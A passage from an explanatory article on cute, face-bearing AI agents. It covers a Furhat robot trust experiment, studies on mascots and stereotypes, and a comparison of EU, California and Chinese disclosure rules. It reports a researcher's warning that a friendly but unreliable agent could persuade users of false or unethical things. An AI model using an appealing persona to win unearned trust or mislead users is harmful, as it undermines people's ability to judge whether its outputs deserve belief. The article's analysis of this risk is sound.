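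Barrow and Moore tested whether the same impressions extend to Furhat, a robot with a human-like head and a digital face projected onto a mask. At the University of Sheffield, 32 people sat opposite the robot and saw eight versions of one face, with large or small eyes, round or narrow eyes, and thin or thick eyebrows. They rated each face on five statements about trust, such as whether the robot was reliable or deceptive. They also played a trust game like Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' game, choosing how many tokens to give each face. Participants never learned how many tokens the robot would return, so earlier rounds could not influence later ones.

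Averaged over the two kinds of eyebrow, the trust ratings out of 7 were:

| | Round eyes | Narrow eyes |
|---|---|---|
| **Large eyes** | 4.15 | 3.94 |
| **Small eyes** | 4.47 | 3.56 |

People trusted the round-eyed faces more, by about 0.56 points overall, a medium-sized difference (*d* of about 0.5). Eye shape also had a significant effect in the trust game. Large eyes did not raise trust overall, although they are the best-known part of the baby schema. Among the round-eyed faces, people trusted those with small eyes more.

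The large eyes may have been badly made. Participants called them "very intense" and "alien in appearance", and Barrow and Moore think the eyes stretched the face too far. The effect of thin eyebrows, another babyish feature, narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055). The published statistics match an analysis that treats the 256 ratings as coming from different people, although everyone rated all eight faces. Treating the ratings this way usually makes such a test less sensitive, so the eyebrows may have had a real effect. The experiment is good evidence that round eyes made this robot seem more trustworthy, but weak evidence for the baby schema as a whole.

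According to *Cute AI mascots*, a 2024 study in the journal *Research in Interactive Marketing* found that a baby-like, whimsical appearance led users to become more attached to an AI agent and to see it as more trustworthy. The researchers encouraged marketers to use cuteness in their AI branding. The finding doesn't show whether the agents deserved the extra trust, a question that matters more to users than to marketers.

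### Whether a cartoon avoids stereotypes and unearned trust

A round beige creature has few of the cues that led people to stereotype robots by gender, such as long hair, curved lips or a narrow waist. But users and designers can easily add gender cues. Agrippa has a Roman man's name and clothes. A bow tie or a pair of glasses might suggest a gender or a profession, and a voice almost always suggests a gender. People who had to choose a gender for ChatGPT tended to call it male, even when it had no face.

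Cuteness may replace a gender stereotype with one about age. Perugia and colleagues found that people rated childlike robots as warmer but less competent. Seeming less competent might be useful for an agent that handles money, because users who doubted its ability might check its work more carefully. But they might also use it only for trivial tasks, which would defeat the company's purpose. Nobody has yet published an experiment that tests this by comparing Jolly with an orb.

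The round-eyed robot gained unearned trust: participants risked more tokens when its eyes were round, although the eyes gave them no information about how many tokens it would return. Round eyes would raise trust in an unreliable agent as much as in a reliable one, so they would not help users tell the two apart.

According to *Cute AI mascots*, Tom Roberts, a researcher at the University of Exeter, found that people relate to AI agents much as they relate to fictional characters, so an agent can seem convincing and friendly even when it is unreliable. Roberts warns that such agents could persuade users of things that are false, unjustified or unethical.

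The warning applies even if, as defenders of cartoons often say, nobody believes they are real. Readers know that a character in a novel doesn't exist and still care what happens to it, and some adopt its opinions. A user could likewise know that Jolly is a drawing and still find it hard to doubt what it says. But the warning covers any AI with a consistent personality, including a text-only chatbot with a warm manner like the one Yazan and colleagues tested.

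Children may be more susceptible than adults. The campaign group Fairplay issued a statement on 30 September about OpenAI and Meta using what it called "kids mascots" for AI agents.

### What the law requires

The main rules on human-like AI in the European Union, California and China deal mostly with disclosure and safeguards. None contains a general ban on giving an AI a face.

| Rules | Limits on appearance | Disclosure and safeguards |
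|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | None | People must know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| California's SB 243 | No limit on faces; operators must take steps to keep sexually explicit images from known minors | A notice if users could mistake the chatbot for a human, a procedure for users at risk of suicide, and regular reminders for minors |
| China's draft of December 2025 | No general limit on faces, but a ban on imitating an older user's relatives | A notice that the service is AI, reminders to take breaks, and an easy way to leave |

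The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and set August 2026 as the start date for Article 50, which requires companies to ensure people are told when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. An AI's appearance can therefore affect what a company has to do. A reasonably attentive person would know that a beige cartoon is not a human, whereas a lifelike adviser on video would almost certainly need a label. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but it would be hard to show that a cartoon's round eyes had caused such harm.

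California's law, signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. Its definition mentions anthropomorphic features, so giving a chatbot a face is legal but could help bring it under the law. Operators must remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that it is time for a break. The law exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, which would probably include the bank's mortgage assistant. Muse is harder to classify because it runs errands but also has a name, a face and a memory of its user.

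China published interim measures on human-like interactive services in April 2026. According to 凤凰网, they regulate services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and large Chinese platforms have begun to withdraw agents with personalities. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and action when a user showed signs of dependence. It targeted the emotional relationship rather than the AI's appearance, though the final measures may differ. ByteDance still presents its chatbot Doubao as a human-like figure, and Alibaba introduced a digital human for its Qwen assistant in the first half of 2026.

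Telling people that they are dealing with an AI keeps them from mistaking it for a human. Users of Muse and Dots are unlikely to make that mistake, and a notice doesn't help them judge whether the agent has found the right flight or a fair price.
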